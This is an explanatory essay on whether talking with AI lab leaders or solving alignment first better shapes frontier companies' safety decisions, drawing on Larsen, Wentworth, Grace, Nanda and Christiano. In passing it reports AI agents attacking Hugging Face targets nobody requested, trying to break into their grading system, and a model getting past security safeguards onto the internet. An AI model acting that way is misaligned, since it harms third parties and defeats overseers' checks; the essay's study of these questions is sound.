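# Can talking with AI company leaders change safety decisions, or should alignment be solved first?

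## Which decisions are at stake and how influence can be judged

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and people who fear that such systems could cause a catastrophe disagree about how to influence those companies. Some try to persuade the companies' leaders. Others work on making AI systems safe and expect the companies to use whatever works. A third group wants governments to set binding limits, whether or not the companies agree. Much of the disagreement is about three factual questions: whether arguments change leaders' minds, whether leaders who change their minds then change what their companies do, and whether companies adopt safety methods that outsiders invent.

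### The companies and the groups around them

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable available. The three that come up most often are OpenAI, where Sam Altman is chief executive and Greg Brockman is president; Anthropic, where co-founder Dario Amodei is chief executive; and Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis. Elon Musk's xAI and Meta also train large models.

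The outside groups that try to influence them work in very different ways:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did some of the earliest technical work on AI risk and now argues for an international halt.
- METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that tests frontier models and reviews companies' assessments of their own risks.
- Redwood Research develops methods for limiting the damage a model could do even if it were working against its developer.
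- Apollo Research tests models for deception and for the hidden pursuit of goals.
- Conjecture is a London start-up that set out to do safety research; its co-founder Connor Leahy is a public opponent of the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.
- ControlAI campaigns among legislators for binding limits on superintelligence.
- Coefficient Giving, which dropped the name Open Philanthropy in November 2025, is a funder. It has directed more than $4 billion, by the Chronicle of Philanthropy's count, to causes that include AI safety.

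### Seven kinds of decision

Engagement here means direct contact with a lab's leaders or staff that aims to change a safety-relevant decision. A decision is safety-relevant if it alters the risk from the company's models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues from the premise that such decisions largely determine the size of the risk, and that good ones can make it very small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Someone who shares that doubt will want bigger changes from the companies, but the companies still have the same decisions to make.

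One decision at stake is whether to start a training run, and at what scale. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The halt is partial, since smaller-scale research continues inside the company, as Amodei acknowledged in the notes to his essay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

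The next decision is how a company uses a finished model internally, which outsiders hear little about. Before release, a model can already do a lot of work for the company, above all by helping to build its successor. Anthropic announced an experimental 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier, before it uses that model for research on making later models more capable. *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, from Diario TI, reports that Amodei proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for a future law. The legal wait would apply only to a much more capable model, but the difference still gives some idea of how much further a leader will go when his rivals must follow the same rule.

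Public release is another decision at stake. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Within days, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* mentioned his remark alongside the launch.

Publishing research can spread dangerous capability or help outsiders check a company's progress. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez, three AI safety strategists who argued in 2022 for persuading the labs, give the example of PaLM, a Google language model that gained about 15 percent in speed by running some of its layers in parallel. They argue that PaLM would probably have been that much slower if the trick had not been published. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI decided in November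 2026 to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, despite the commercial sensitivity, because it thinks the figure could help set common safety thresholds.

A company also decides how many people and how much computing power to give safety work. UA.News reports that during its delay Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 further staff to follow. The company pays for this safety work and also loses the revenue-generating work those people would have done.

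Companies decide separately how much access to give outsiders. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-level access. An outside assessor who works inside a company on these terms is called an embedded evaluator. The team has six members and cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture, according to a Reuters story that NDTV published as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

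The last kind of decision is a company's position on regulation, both what its leaders say and what its lobbyists do. Amodei wants any federal law to set minimum standards that states may exceed. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, accuses technology companies of having long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, including one in Massachusetts.

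Outsiders can check some of these decisions far more easily than others. Anyone can see a release, but almost nobody outside the company can see whether staff used a new model for capability research on day 13 of a 14-day wait. This is one reason evaluators' access affects the value of the other promises.

### Alignment, its price and three strategies

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. An alignment failure drew wide attention in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that graded their work.

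Safer methods usually carry an alignment tax, which is the extra cost, delay or lost performance that a developer accepts by using them instead of the cheapest method. For example, a safer way of training might need a fifth more computing power for the same result, or the developer might wait six weeks while engineers improve a model's safeguards. Adoption means that a company uses a safety technique in its real training or deployment. A research paper about the technique or a chief executive's praise for it does not count. Larsen and colleagues guessed in 2022 that if OpenAI or DeepMind built human-level AI within a few years, each safety measure on one well-known list would have about a 20 percent chance of being used. They had no data behind the number, but it shows that they thought a good safety idea was unlikely to be used just because it existed.

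Their strategy was therefore to make the labs more worried and give them specific things to do. The main rival strategy is to find the technical solution first. Its supporters believe that the labs "already care; they just lack solutions", in Larsen and colleagues' wording of the objection to their own plan. A third strategy is to work through governments. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to restrict AI training, while AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation may be a good place to start.

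The three strategies overlap. An experiment in which a model learns the wrong goal is technical research, but it can also help persuade a lab's leaders, and Larsen and colleagues recommend such experiments for that reason. Amodei runs a lab and also calls for laws. It is useful to distinguish the strategies by what each depends on. Persuasion depends on leaders changing their minds, technical research on finding a method that works and is practical to use, and regulation on government action.

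### A test with four steps

Engagement changes the risk only if four things happen in order.

1. *Contact.* Someone who wants a change reaches a person with real influence over the decision.
2. *Belief.* That person comes to think something that he or she did not think before.
3. *Decision.* The company does something that it would not otherwise have done.
4. *Survival.* The company keeps to the decision once it becomes costly.

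Each step depends on the one before, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a campaign has an 80 percent chance of reaching the right person, a 40 percent chance of changing that person's belief, a 40 percent chance that the new belief changes a decision and a 50 percent chance that the decision lasts. The campaign would then have about a 6 percent chance of success. Guaranteeing contact would raise that only to 8 percent, whereas doubling the chance that a changed belief changes a decision would raise it to nearly 13 percent. A long list of meetings with chief executives is therefore weak evidence that engagement works.

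A leader may already accept that AI could be catastrophic and still race because he expects his rivals to race whatever he does. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. A conversation that gave Altman good reason to trust a competitor's restraint could change a decision without changing his estimate of the risk.

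Whether a promise survives takes the longest to judge. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments and makes no permanent commitment to them. The company has said it will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its security progress by January. Companies also face pressure to go faster. OpenAI says its own pause in September came at a "real competitive cost", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the United States cannot pause because China will not. A promise that has not yet faced such pressure has passed only the decision step.

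### What a public statement can show

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on a Saturday in September 2026. Such statements are evidence about what lab leaders believe, but they are weak evidence about decisions unless they include something outsiders can later check. Amodei's essay that day met this condition by committing Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and METR's team had begun to receive its access by mid-October.

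A statement is limited evidence even of what a leader believes, because leaders have other reasons to speak. When OpenAI calls for common standards, it is asking for rules that would let a company take more time over safety without losing ground to faster rivals, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* explains. A worried company could sensibly ask for this, but so could one that had just paused and wanted others to share the burden. Anthropic's November announcement is also harder to interpret because the company had listed its shares eleven days earlier. But new shareholders are unlikely to welcome a delay to the next product, so the timing, if anything, suggests that the announcement was sincere.

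A statement may also express a belief that its author has held for years. Amodei dates his work on AI risk to 2016. In September 2026 he called for a slowdown. He says a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. By this account, his conclusion changed because the models did, without anyone having to persuade him.

Altman's post of 30 November comes closer to a first-person account of a change of mind. He proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence and added that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about". The accompanying essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, sets out OpenAI's case for such limits. In his post, Altman gives reasons for the new position but doesn't name any person or conversation that led him to it.

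### Tracing a decision to its cause

Suppose a researcher warns a chief executive about a danger in June and the company delays a model in September. The researcher's influence is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done without the warning. Nobody can observe what it would have done, and several other causes usually affect the company's decisions in the same months.

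Events are the obvious influence on safety decisions besides conversation. Amodei names two that convinced him to slow down: the acceleration of AI progress as AI systems began to help build their successors, and the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's September pause followed an incident in which one of its models got past security safeguards and onto the internet. Competition for staff is another influence, though it is less visible from outside. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". He has a stake in this claim, and Mowshowitz worries that candidates may cite the practice just to fit in, which would give the other companies a false idea of its importance. Mowshowitz also remarks that Anthropic sometimes does the right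 or wrong thing because circumstances force it to, in ways that are not obvious.

METR's access to Anthropic shows how hard influence can be to judge. The two were certainly in contact, since METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. Anthropic had also made a public promise in September and signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. In the week of the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though a source said Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. Under the final terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question redactions. Negotiation very probably shaped those terms. It is harder to tell whether it had much to do with the decision to admit evaluators at all, because the promise, the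 accord and the press coverage could also explain that decision.

Self-reports can also understate the influence of conversations. Amodei concedes that the Hugging Face attack is easy to dismiss because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He took it as a warning, perhaps partly because of a decade of argument about AI risk. If so, the earlier conversations contributed too, and a leader who names only the attack gives them too little credit. Advocates and their funders, however, have a strong incentive to claim too much credit.

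Better evidence exists, but it is rare. Political scientists who trace decisions to their causes look for details that only one explanation would predict. Examples include a policy that reproduces an outsider's specific proposal, an internal document that predates the event that supposedly forced the change, or a rival company that saw the same events, had no contact with the outsider and chose differently. A decision that hurts the company and matches what a particular adviser asked for is much stronger evidence of influence than a friendly meeting followed by a speech.

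## The case for persuading the people who decide

Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez used to tell nearly every technically minded person they met who worried about AI to work on alignment. In 2022 they changed their minds and published *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*. They argued that about half of all alignment researchers should work on delaying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They thought about a fifth were doing so at the time. Much of the work they proposed involved engaging with the labs.

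### What a bought year is worth

Suppose that 300 people do alignment research and that one of them, of average ability, has a year to spend. If she spends it on research, she adds a three-hundredth of what the field produces that year. If she spends it on delaying AGI, all 300 researchers gain the extra time, so she breaks even with a delay of a three-hundredth of a year, or a little over a day. Larsen and colleagues roughly estimated that an hour spent on delaying AGI produces between 1.5 and 5 hours of research, adjusted for quality. They were already revising the figure when they published it.

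The exchange looks even better for a typical researcher if ability is very unequal. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that the best alignment researchers are worth more than 50 to 100 times as much as the median one. When a median researcher buys an extra day before dangerous AI arrives, the best researchers get that day too. Larsen and colleagues would let anyone with a promising approach continue their research, and move those who have tried for years without finding one to buying time. They admit that it is extremely hard to tell which of the most talented junior researchers will become exceptional.

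The timing of a delay also matters. Larsen and colleagues most value time gained near the end, such as when a test catches a nearly finished AGI misbehaving and the lab stops and warns its rivals. The field would then be larger and understand the problem better than ever before. Researchers could study the kind of system that needs to be safe, and they could use AI assistants, which might make a year of research worth 5 to 10 times as much as a year in 2022. An earlier delay, won for example by persuading labs to publish less, still gives researchers more time for work that must be done in sequence, but it doesn't give them those assistants or that knowledge of the final design.

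This case assumes that alignment is hard. Larsen and colleagues thought that current approaches were unlikely to work and AGI was probably 5 to 15 years away. Someone who expects ordinary engineering to produce safe AGI will think that delay mainly postpones the benefits.

### Why the labs looked within reach

Larsen and colleagues wanted to make people at the labs more worried and give them specific things to do, because they thought the date of AGI depended largely on the combination of the two. Leaders who are worried but don't know what to do will probably keep training models, and they will probably ignore a list of precautions if they aren't worried.

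On this view, only a few organisations mattered. The guess in 2022 was that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others were more than six months ahead of less careful competitors. Many of their leaders already took the risk seriously. If these labs slowed down together, they could delay AGI for everyone by roughly the length of their lead.

The labs saw themselves as in a race, which made them harder to persuade. Larsen and colleagues traced much of the racing to two fears: that a rival would use powerful AI irresponsibly, and that a rival's AI would be misaligned. Both fears are beliefs about other people, so meetings between the labs might weaken them. Anthropic had recently held a retreat on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, with researchers from several labs. Larsen and colleagues wanted more events like it.

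Their sequel, *Ways to buy time*, also published in 2022, suggests forms of engagement such as talks at the labs, one-to-one conversations with researchers and demonstrations of models misbehaving. It also suggests finding faults in the alignment plans that the labs' researchers trust. Many of these researchers already know about the alignment problem and believe that an existing method will solve it. They would learn nothing new from a general warning, but a good criticism of the method would address the reason for their confidence.

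The plan's weakest point is its reliance on the leading labs' head start. If the careful labs slow down, a careless one may reach AGI first, and Larsen himself considered this the strongest argument against buying time. Larsen and colleagues answered that most of the danger came from having no solution to alignment, so a better chance of finding one was worth the risk of a less careful lab getting to AGI first. They also hoped that habits such as outside audits would spread to newcomers, because talented people might refuse to work for a company without them. But more companies have entered the field since they wrote in 2022, including Elon Musk's xAI, so a campaign that reached only the three original labs would probably buy less time now.

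### Which person, and which decision

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought plans of this kind were too vague. In a discussion with Larsen, he proposed a rule that, before trying to persuade anyone, people should work out exactly who should take which actions.

Wentworth gave the example of a start-up that sells software to hospitals. It could advertise online and in medical magazines and hope that the right people saw the ads. Wentworth would instead list the hospitals, use each one's website to work out who probably decides on software purchases, and approach those people directly, waiting outside their houses if necessary. For AI, this means finding out who at a lab really decides whether to publish a technical advance, and then taking that person through the reasoning until they see why holding it back is right. Persuading them that AI might be dangerous is not enough. Wentworth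 thought that identifying and reaching the right people accounted for about 80 percent of the value of such work. He warned that a company's official leaders rarely control all the important decisions.

He allowed that talking to a lab's ordinary employees might do some good, but he doubted that it would do much. He calls treating a small good as sufficient reason to act the epsilon fallacy, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a tiny quantity. For example, a novice programmer spends a week making a slow program 0.3 percent faster, then argues that the change was an improvement, or that a hundred more like it would add up. If the programmer had first measured which part of the code was slow, the same effort or less might have doubled the program's speed. Similarly, a campaigner who gives a well-received talk to junior engineers has to compare it with what a week spent persuading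 the right executive could have achieved.

Larsen accepted the rule but did not think it covered everything. He wanted the labs to stop publishing advances in capability right away. He could also list the kinds of decision likely to matter later: how to design and scale models, how far to cooperate with rival labs when AGI was close, and when to use a model internally or release it. He could not say in advance what the right choices would be, because they would depend on events that nobody could foresee and that outsiders might never hear about. He therefore wanted people throughout a lab to think well about catastrophic risk, so that the company would make better decisions later. He believed that OpenAI had only about a hundred employees, with few steps between an engineer and the leadership.

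Wentworth conceded that a campaigner could talk to everyone in a group of a hundred. OpenAI now has thousands of employees, so this concession no longer helps Larsen much. Wentworth was also suspicious of anyone who planned to improve other people's decisions but could not say which ones. The people such a campaigner recruits may have no better idea of what to do, or may not be in a position to do it.

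Larsen imagined a case in which an ordinary employee's concern would matter. In this scenario, OpenAI and DeepMind are racing to build AGI. An OpenAI employee testing a model during training notices that its intelligence is rising far past human level. The employee stops the run and takes a graph of the results to the company's leaders, who immediately tell DeepMind how close both companies are to a dangerous system. Both stop scaling. They use their lead of perhaps six months to solve alignment with the help of AI of roughly human ability, and then release a safe superintelligence.

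The start of the story supports Larsen. Nobody listing OpenAI's important decision-makers would have included this employee, and if the executives had been the only ones who understood the danger, the run would have continued until one of them happened to look. The rest of the story supports Wentworth. The halt lasts because OpenAI's leaders believe the graph and choose to call a competitor, DeepMind, whose leaders believe them. Perhaps a dozen people make those choices, and a campaigner could have named most of them years earlier.

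Wentworth's rule can cover the employee too if campaigners apply it to jobs as well as to named people. Somebody has to watch each training run, and a company can decide in advance that this person may stop it without asking. Anyone who wants Larsen's story to come true would probably do better to ask a lab for that policy than to give a talk to its whole staff. But the policy would be useless if the person on duty did not understand the graph or was afraid to act on it, and general concern among employees would help with both problems.

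### Whether restraint is too much to ask

Some people who would welcome a delay have never tried to bring one about because they assume it is impossible. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, accuses them of a double standard. She works at AI Impacts, a research group, and had watched people spend years trying to design a perfectly safe godlike machine, only to dismiss as delusional the idea of persuading enough people not to build a dangerous one. She collected their objections, some of them from the blogger Scott Alexander:

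- A slowdown would mostly restrain the United States and the most careful companies, so reckless ones would get there first.
- Worldwide coordination is out of reach.
- Campaigning for a slowdown would betray friends at the AI companies, whose goodwill helps to make the labs take safety seriously.
- It is practically impossible to convince AI professors of the danger, let alone everyone else.
- A delay would last a few years at most, and humanity can't do without AGI for ever.
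- Faster progress now may be safer, for example because it makes sudden jumps less likely.
- Particular ways of slowing down cost too much, such as giving up jobs in which safety-minded people learn useful skills and influence their employers.
- Advanced AI would protect humanity from other catastrophes.
- Regulators understand too little about advanced AI to control it well.

Grace challenges the assumption that nobody can hold back a valuable technology with examples of people doing so. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year. Early researchers in recombinant DNA organised a moratorium on their own work. Countries with very different cultures have barely pursued human cloning, even without an explicit agreement. Most of these examples involve regulators or the disapproval of a whole profession,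 so they are weaker evidence that a chief executive will hold back voluntarily.

Grace's answer to the argument about racing is more useful to someone preparing to talk to a lab leader. In one of her simple games, two players each choose whether to build a powerful AI. A player who builds loses one unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe in which everyone loses ten units. If there is no catastrophe, a player who built alone takes ten units from the other. One player's average results are as follows.

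| | Rival builds | Rival holds off |
|---|---|---|
| Player builds | −6 | −1 |
| Player holds off | −10 | 0 |

Each player does best by copying the other. If the rival builds, a player loses six units by building and ten by holding off. If the rival holds off, holding off is better by one unit. In an ordinary arms race, by contrast, each side does better by building, regardless of what the other does.

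The same payoffs show how worried a leader must be before a conversation can make a difference. If the chance of catastrophe is below 45 percent, building is the better choice whatever the rival does. Between 45 and 90 percent, it is better only if the rival builds too. The lower threshold is so high because extinction is no worse than losing the race in this game. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100 units instead of ten, the threshold falls to about 8 percent. Grace cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5 to 10 percent, so a leader with ordinary views could be above or below that threshold. A fairly small change of belief might then matter, provided that he also trusted his rival not to build.

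In another of Grace's models, a lab should put everything into safety even though its rival is racing. The model assumes that unaligned AGI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and that the lab gives up a 50 percent chance of finishing first by choosing safety. But half the benefit of its safety work reaches the rival, and this is worth more than the lost chance of winning. Grace calls her models flawed, and she gets different answers when she changes the numbers. Still, they show that a leader who says he has no choice but to race is relying on particular assumptions, which an adviser can ask him to defend.

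Grace also thinks that people are easier to convince than her friends believe. She discussed AI risk with Uber drivers, her therapist and a make-up artist, and found many of them receptive. These conversations are poor evidence about lab leaders, since an Uber driver gives up nothing by agreeing with her. Her stronger point is that many people already accept the argument but have not yet acted on it, so a campaigner can help them act without having to convince them first. She guesses that convincing the ten most relevant lab leaders that the risk deserves priority would produce "a decent slow-down", though she says she has little evidence for it.

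Even a leader who becomes convinced may not slow down. Wentworth's example was Musk, who took the warnings seriously and responded by helping to found OpenAI. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks this reaction is common, and that people who hear how powerful AGI will be mostly want to help build it so that they have a say in its use. Both points count against vague warnings more than against Wentworth's kind of persuasion, in which the campaigner asks for a particular decision and explains why.

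### Getting a hearing inside a large company

Neel Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In a 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that an organisation of more than about a thousand people cannot work as one mind with one goal. Its leaders delegate decisions to other busy people, who listen to their own advisers. A question moves up to more senior staff if it is important or if people lower down disagree about it.

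He once assumed that a safety team could do little, because somebody was probably already doing anything that would make the company money, and nobody would allow anything that wouldn't. He now thinks this was badly wrong, because companies generally employ nobody whose whole job is to look for missed opportunities. Many useful safety measures have no opponents, yet they happen late or never unless a safety team takes them on. This makes the case for engagement easier to meet, since an advocate can sometimes get a measure adopted without changing anybody's mind about the risk of catastrophe.

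For contested decisions, Nanda sees a lot of potential in becoming a neutral technical adviser whom the decision-makers trust, someone who knows the subject thoroughly and is not ideological. He wants DeepMind's safety team to say so when an alarming claim is scaremongering, because otherwise nobody will listen when something really is wrong. He says his manager, Rohin Shah, has been very influential in this way. But Nanda was praising his own boss in public and describes no particular decision that Shah changed, so his account explains how an adviser could have influence but is weaker evidence that Shah did.

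A company also listens more to advisers once it has committed to act. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is a set of published rules that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards. When the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an early-warning level for helping with cyberattacks, the framework required safeguards to be ready before a later threshold. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that this created a lot of energy and interest in developing the safeguards. He thinks of such rules as a way to produce the urgency of a crisis without the harm.

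Shah himself has a low opinion of most people's arguments for working on alignment. In a 2022 comment on *Ways to buy time*, he said he had asked at least 19 people for one, and only two had given him one without a clear flaw. Several had no good answer when he pointed out that InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, basically did what its users wanted when it could, and asked why a larger version should be any different. He guessed that about 50 people in the world could satisfy him. The test was small and Shah was the only judge, but a sceptical researcher at a lab could easily ask the same question. Shah concluded that large-scale outreach would probably do harm, and that people who wanted to improve coordination or safety standards should join the labs' safety teams.

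Nanda gives outsiders more encouragement, though his advice complicates Wentworth's rule. Someone who emails Shah is unlikely to get much of his time, but a person who joined the team in the past year may well reply and can pass a good idea upwards. So even when a campaigner knows who will make a decision, the best first contact may be that person's junior colleague. Nanda also praises Redwood Research and METR for talking to lab staff throughout their research instead of only at the end.

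Beth Barnes, who founded METR, doubts that many researchers can steer a company from inside, according to Rob Wiblin, who spoke to her in 2025 before interviewing Nanda for 80,000 Hours. She thought many technical people had joined AI companies hoping to influence management's decisions. Influencing them requires talking to everybody involved and building agreement among them, which in her view is a specialised skill. Researchers spend most of their time on research and, she thought, may not be good at internal politics anyway.

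Nanda agreed that this was partly true. Joining a frontier company just out of concern for safety is "probably better than nothing", he said, but people do much better with a plan. Most of those who improve safety at DeepMind don't try to steer the company themselves. A few senior people deal with the rest of the organisation, and the others supply them with support for their case, such as evidence that a technique works or code that is ready to use. A busy manager can accept finished code much more easily than a request for engineers' time. This arrangement answers Barnes's point about skills and time for most researchers, because only a few have to be good at persuasion. However, it makes the safety team dependent on those few, and the team could lose much of its influence if they left.

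## The case for solving alignment first and persuading later

If a programmer can persuade a busy manager by showing them finished code, researchers might persuade a lab's leaders by showing them a finished solution to alignment. On this view, researchers should concentrate on finding a method that works before they try to persuade the labs.

### Why a good method might sell itself

The argument starts from AI developers' self-interest. If a misaligned AI kills everyone, they die too, so they have every reason to use a method that would prevent this. Buck Shlegeris, who now runs Redwood Research, offered two comparisons in a 2020 talk, *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*. Nobody has to campaign for spaceships to Mars to carry enough food, because the passengers don't want to starve. There is also no need to warn the public about cars with a gun in the steering wheel that shoots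 the driver, because nobody would buy one.

Shlegeris meant these examples as a challenge to his own field. If people generally avoid buying things that will kill them, AI companies may solve the problem themselves, and anyone who disagrees has to explain how AI differs from the car. One difference is that a driver can see the gun, while nobody can yet reliably tell by looking inside an AI model whether it would turn on its owners. But leaders who can't see the danger may not see why they need a solution either. The case for solving alignment first therefore works only if the problem is too hard for companies to solve in the ordinary course of business, yet obvious enough that their leaders will want the solution when someone offers it.

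Leaders who already have private doubts would fit that description. RHollerith, in *All of RHollerith's Comments + Replies* on LessWrong, guesses that lab leaders doubt the safety of their work enough to adopt an effective method if they could get one. He adds that it would help if the inventors didn't seem to care who got the credit. Some of these doubts became public in September 2026, when the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace.

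A leader also needs less convincing to adopt a safer method than to act on a warning. Before halting a training run at a campaigner's request, a chief executive has to believe that AI could be catastrophic, that the company's precautions are inadequate, and probably that rivals won't take advantage of the halt. If a researcher offers a safer way of training instead, the executive only has to believe that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. He might believe this because he fears extinction, or because his customers want a better-behaved product.

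Persuasion also takes researchers' time. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 essay, accepted an estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers, when perhaps 100,000 or more people worked on machine learning. At OpenAI, about seven of some 400 employees were on the team for aligning more capable future systems. If one of those seven spent a year in meetings, the world's alignment research would shrink noticeably. Larsen and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from a similar headcount, but buying time is worthwhile only for researchers who are good at it, and Barnes has doubts about researchers' skill at company politics.

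All this assumes that somebody can find the method before the labs need it. Shlegeris admitted that it is very hard to solve a technical problem decades ahead. The only example he could think of was cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers, and he suspected that its inventors just liked the puzzle. He still thought early work was worthwhile, because researchers can study easier versions of the problem. For example, if he had an infinitely fast computer on a USB drive, he would not know how to use it to make a drug for a particular disease, and he was not even sure how to make a million dollars with it safely. Aligning real machine-learning systems must be at least as hard. A solution to the easier problem might partly carry over, and failure to find one would be an early warning.

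### What the 0.6 estimate is worth

RHollerith also wrote that it is almost impossible to make certain that the leading lab adopts an effective method, but easy to act so that the probability of adoption is 0.6. He gave no data for this guess, and he could not have watched a lab decide whether to adopt a complete solution, because nobody has found one. Larsen and colleagues' guess of 20 percent, which is equally unsupported, was for single precautions, and a lab would presumably be more willing to adopt a complete solution.

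Richard Hollerith, who made the estimate, does not recommend solving alignment first. In September 2023 he gave a probability of 0.92 that AI research would end all human life. His probability had been about 0.4 until Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, went public with his own pessimism in April 2022. Hollerith considers the alignment project almost hopeless. He thinks alignment research has so far made things slightly worse, because people who want more capable AI can use what it publishes. He has more hope that some group will become powerful enough to ban AI research.

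His position is consistent. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers have a 5 percent chance of finding a method in time, and that there is a 60 percent chance that the leading lab would then adopt it. The chance of success is 3 percent. Guaranteed adoption would raise it only to 5 percent, whereas a 20 percent chance of finding the method would raise it to 12 percent. So finding the method is the harder part, as people who favor solving alignment first argue. But a pessimist can agree and still campaign to stop the labs, if the campaign has a better than 3 percent chance of working. Easy adoption is a good reason to do alignment research only for people who think they can solve alignment.

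### Methods that labs can use today

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano guessed that failing to align AI would make the future about 10 percent worse on average. He said he had made the number up, and that it would be higher if AI came soon. He left OpenAI in January 2021, largely to work on the theory of alignment, and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that at first consisted only of him.

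Christiano (2021) explained in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session that spring, how he expected ARC's work to lead to a better future. He would look for algorithmic ideas, or ideally a whole algorithm, that worked well in practice, that labs could adopt immediately, and that would make later alignment problems much easier. He would then demonstrate their value. To get labs to use them, he would publish them, talk to people at the labs, advise those who were pressing the labs on what to ask for, and consult for labs that wanted help.

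This plan involves a good deal of engagement, but Christiano would start most of it later, when he had an algorithm to discuss. Larsen and colleagues wanted to give worried leaders specific things to do, and testing could make an algorithm an excellent option. If the labs refused, Christiano argued, people who care about alignment would at least have one proposal that they all liked and could campaign for together, and any lab that became serious about alignment would know what to do.

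He also hoped to offer labs well-supported advice on deployment. A lab might follow a recognised best practice to look responsible to its employees, funders or competitors, even if its leaders weren't worried about catastrophe. However, a company that follows a practice for appearances will probably choose the cheapest version, so the advice would have to be precise enough for outsiders to notice when a lab wasn't fully following it.

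Christiano was unusually well placed to carry out such a plan. He had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models and was one of the main inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, according to TIME, people rank a model's responses by how helpful they are, and the model learns to produce responses that it predicts they will rate highly. The Dwarkesh Podcast introduced him as the person labs and governments turn to for advice on their safety plans. An unknown researcher with an equally good algorithm would find it much harder to get labs to listen. But Christiano earned much of that trust by doing useful research, so doing research first can also help a researcher persuade people later. ARC later worked with the big labs on identifying when models would be too unsafe to keep scaling.

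### A formal solution

The research organisation Orthogonal thinks the labs are building the wrong kind of system. It wants to write a goal entirely in mathematics, then design an AI that takes this goal as input and pursues it. The goal should lead an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power to do good things. Orthogonal's best candidate is QACI. Orthogonal prefers mathematics to ordinary language because an AI would interpret words using its own concepts, which may change as it learns and improves itself.

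Once Orthogonal has a design that would save the world, it may ask the large AI companies to merge with it and help complete the work. It doesn't see much point in approaching them or governments about the risk before then, because it expects governance to gain a few years at most and fears that people who hear about the danger will be impressed by AI and join the race. Orthogonal thinks humanity will probably die anyway and that its plan may save fewer than one in ten possible futures, but it knows of no better plan.

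Orthogonal would therefore have only one big request to make of the labs, but it would be very demanding. The labs would have to put aside systems that cost them billions of dollars and join a small group of theorists.

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, has another reason for working on solutions. He would shut down all AGI development if it were up to him, but he doesn't see how to get all of humanity to stop, so he looks for ways to align the kinds of AGI that people are already building. For agents based on language models, he suggests combining several methods and making instruction-following the agent's central goal, so that people can correct its mistakes. His reasoning assumes only that labs will accept a better way of doing what they already do.

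### Three things that people call a solution

Christiano's algorithm and Orthogonal's formula would require very different conversations with a lab. A method that clearly works but costs a lot falls between the two.

| What researchers bring | What a leader has to accept | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| A cheap improvement to current training | The product will be at least as good | The lab's own engineers |
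| A costly method with strong evidence | The danger justifies the price, even if rivals don't pay it | Safety researchers with access to the lab's models |
| A theory that few people can check | The lab should change course because certain experts say so | A handful of specialists |

Labs need the least persuasion to adopt alignment improvements that cost them little. RLHF is a good example, because a model that gives more helpful answers is also a better product. *Reshaping the AI Industry* (2022), by Thane Ruthenis, who writes about alignment on LessWrong, recommends deliberately looking for such research. The industry likes measurable results, problems that divide neatly into parts, and profit. Ruthenis argues that if alignment research offered these, labs would almost certainly use it in every major model. His favourite candidate is interpretability.

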